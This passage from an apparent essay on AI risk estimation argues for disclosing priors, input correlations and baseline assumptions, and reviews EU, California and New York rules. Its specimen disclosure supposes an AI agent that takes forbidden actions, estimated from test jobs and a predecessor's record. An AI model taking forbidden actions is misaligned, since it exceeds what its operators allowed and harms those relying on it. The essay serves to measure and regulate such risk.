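Full prior tables are worthwhile for trials and evaluations, because the calculations take little compute and the prior is often a few lines of code. But the choice of tasks changed METR's results more than the penalty did, so an evaluator who varied only the priors would make the results look more stable than they are. The table should also include the main alternatives for tasks and curves. Models like Davidson's, which start from a declared distribution, can follow the same rule. A forecaster who extends a trend should show several growth curves.

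Misuse risk models need to state how their inputs are linked, as well as give a range for each one. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current risk models assume that their inputs are independent, which is rarely justified. Suppose an attack has two steps and gangs succeed at each one half the time. If the steps are independent, a quarter of attacks succeed. If instead half the gangs are skilled and succeed at each step 90% of the time, and the rest succeed only 10% of the time, 41% of attacks succeed. Each step has the same overall success rate in both cases, so a table of input ranges would not show the difference. An attack with nine steps has 36 pairs of steps that might be linked. Nobody can estimate all 36 links well, but modellers can say what they assumed and show one case with strong links.

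AI risk modelers should also say how much of the danger their models cover. Murray and colleagues counted 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and method in cybersecurity, many of them implausible, and published nine scenarios. A total from a few scenarios is probably closer to a lower bound than to a central estimate. This matters a great deal if a regulator compares the total with a limit, but not much for deciding which attack to defend against first.

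Baselines also go out of date. Workshop participants wanted modellers to record the assumption behind each input, the evidence for it and their confidence in it. For the ransomware model, one entry might read: "AI gives gangs little help. Evidence: leading models solved few hacking puzzles in 2024. Confidence: moderate." A new attack campaign or a much better test score would prompt someone to review the entry. Participants didn't agree on how often to update a model, but they generally preferred responding to such events over relying only on a fixed schedule.

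Such records are worth starting soon because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, data on attacks without AI will become harder to find as attackers adopt it in ways investigators can't see. Eventually researchers may be able to measure a baseline only by recruiting people and withholding AI from them, as the uplift trials did.

Surveys and tournaments have no prior to vary, so for them the proposed rules are about transparency. The rules would still have helped readers. Publishing several averages takes little work and shows whether the result depends on a few high answers. Publishing the question wording lets readers look for anchors. Researchers who can't test several formats should say which ones they did not try.

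This intermediate position is better than either copying the clinical rules or rejecting them. Its main weakness is that the rules are least strict for the estimates most affected by starting assumptions, because the estimates that depend most on judgement are also the hardest to break into components.

### A specimen disclosure

The AI agent from the earlier example shows how short a disclosure can be. Suppose its predecessor took one forbidden action in 1,000 jobs, and the developer uses that record as the prior. The developer could write:

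> We estimate 770 forbidden actions per million jobs (95% credible interval 20 to 2,800). The agent took none in 300 different test jobs. Our prior, Beta(1, 999), reflects its predecessor's record of one forbidden action in 1,000 jobs and supplies 77% of the information. We registered this prior before testing. A uniform prior gives an estimate of 3,300 per million, and Beta(1, 9999), which an outside reviewer suggested, gives 97. With priors of the form Beta(1, N − 1), where N is the number of jobs the prior counts as, the estimate meets our limit of 1,000 per million only if N is more than 700. We assume, but have not tested, that these jobs resemble real use. Our data and code are public.

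A developer who published only the first two sentences would imply that the test had shown the agent to be within the limit. The rest of the statement explains that most of the support comes from an older system. Running another 700 jobs would probably be easier than arguing about that system, and if the agent completed them without a failure, the estimate would fall just below the limit even under the uniform prior.

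The statement leaves open whether the predecessor's jobs should count as much as the new agent's. Halving their weight changes the prior to Beta(0.5, 499.5) and lowers the estimate from 770 to 625 failures per million jobs. The estimate falls because the discount halves the weight of the only failure on record along with that of the successes, so the new agent's 300 clean jobs have more influence. Since a weaker prior can give a less cautious answer, a reviewer should ask for the recalculated figure.

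### Who could require disclosure

Europe has the most detailed rules. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes how providers of the most advanced models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The Code is voluntary, and companies may demonstrate compliance in other ways, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission's enforcement powers begin on 2 August 2026, according to the same overview.

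Companies that sign the Code promise to use "at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods". The glossary in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines the state of the art as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology that goes beyond best practice. It defines best practice as whatever AI providers accept as the best methods at the time. Neither definition names a method, so a company and a regulator could reasonably disagree about whether the phrase covers a prior sensitivity analysis.

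Signatories must also estimate the probability and severity of each risk, but they may use words such as "moderate" or "critical". A company that answers "moderate" has also made starting assumptions, but readers have no number to recalculate. Regulators could still ask the company whether its label would change under different assumptions.

Other provisions come closer to requiring disclosure. Companies must estimate when they will reach the next level of risk and explain the assumptions and uncertainties behind the estimate. They may use aggregate forecasts and surveys for this, so the aggregation rule could affect the estimated date. In a report to the EU's AI Office, they must justify their risk estimates and describe foreseeable conditions that would invalidate their case for releasing a model. The 700-job figure in the specimen would fit well in that description. They must also leave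 a safety margin that accounts for possible errors in the assessment and for how accurate similar assessments have been.

Under these provisions, the AI Office has good grounds to ask for a sensitivity analysis, but a company could plausibly claim to comply without one. In either case, the public would see less than the AI Office, because companies have to publish summaries only when necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information.

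Companies could easily add a standard statement to their existing documents. METR (2025) has released a template for safety frameworks, based mainly on the Code, that includes a section on estimated timelines to higher levels of risk. The template is in the public domain, so anyone can add a disclosure statement to it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), says the law also requires greater transparency in defining and assessing catastrophic risk thresholds. According to Jackson and colleagues, the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. This definition sets a minimum size for the harm, but these accounts mention no required method for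 estimating its probability. An analysis for the California State Assembly calls the bill's approach "very light-touch".

According to the bill summary published by CalMatters, SB 53 requires developers to describe how they approach incorporating national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices. If a standards body adopted a rule on disclosing priors, developers in California would have to explain how they were approaching it, even if they were not following it.

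New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to establish and disclose safety frameworks for severe harms and to report critical safety incidents. Jackson and colleagues mention no particular estimation method in their account of the act, and they conclude more generally that regulators have largely left risk assessment methods undefined.

A stronger arrangement would resemble drug approval. Touzet and colleagues outline a process in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with preset limits before certifying an AI system for release. A regulator with that power could refuse an estimate that did not disclose its priors. Under the EU's Code, by contrast, companies write their own criteria for acceptable risk. Jackson and colleagues expect a process with preset limits to need simpler and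 more repeatable models than exploratory research does, so developers would have fewer kinds of model to choose from.

Research funders and journals could act sooner, because they don't need a new law. A funder could make a disclosure statement a condition of its grants, and a journal could ask for one with each submission. Neither requirement would much affect the estimates that companies produce themselves and use to decide whether to release a model.
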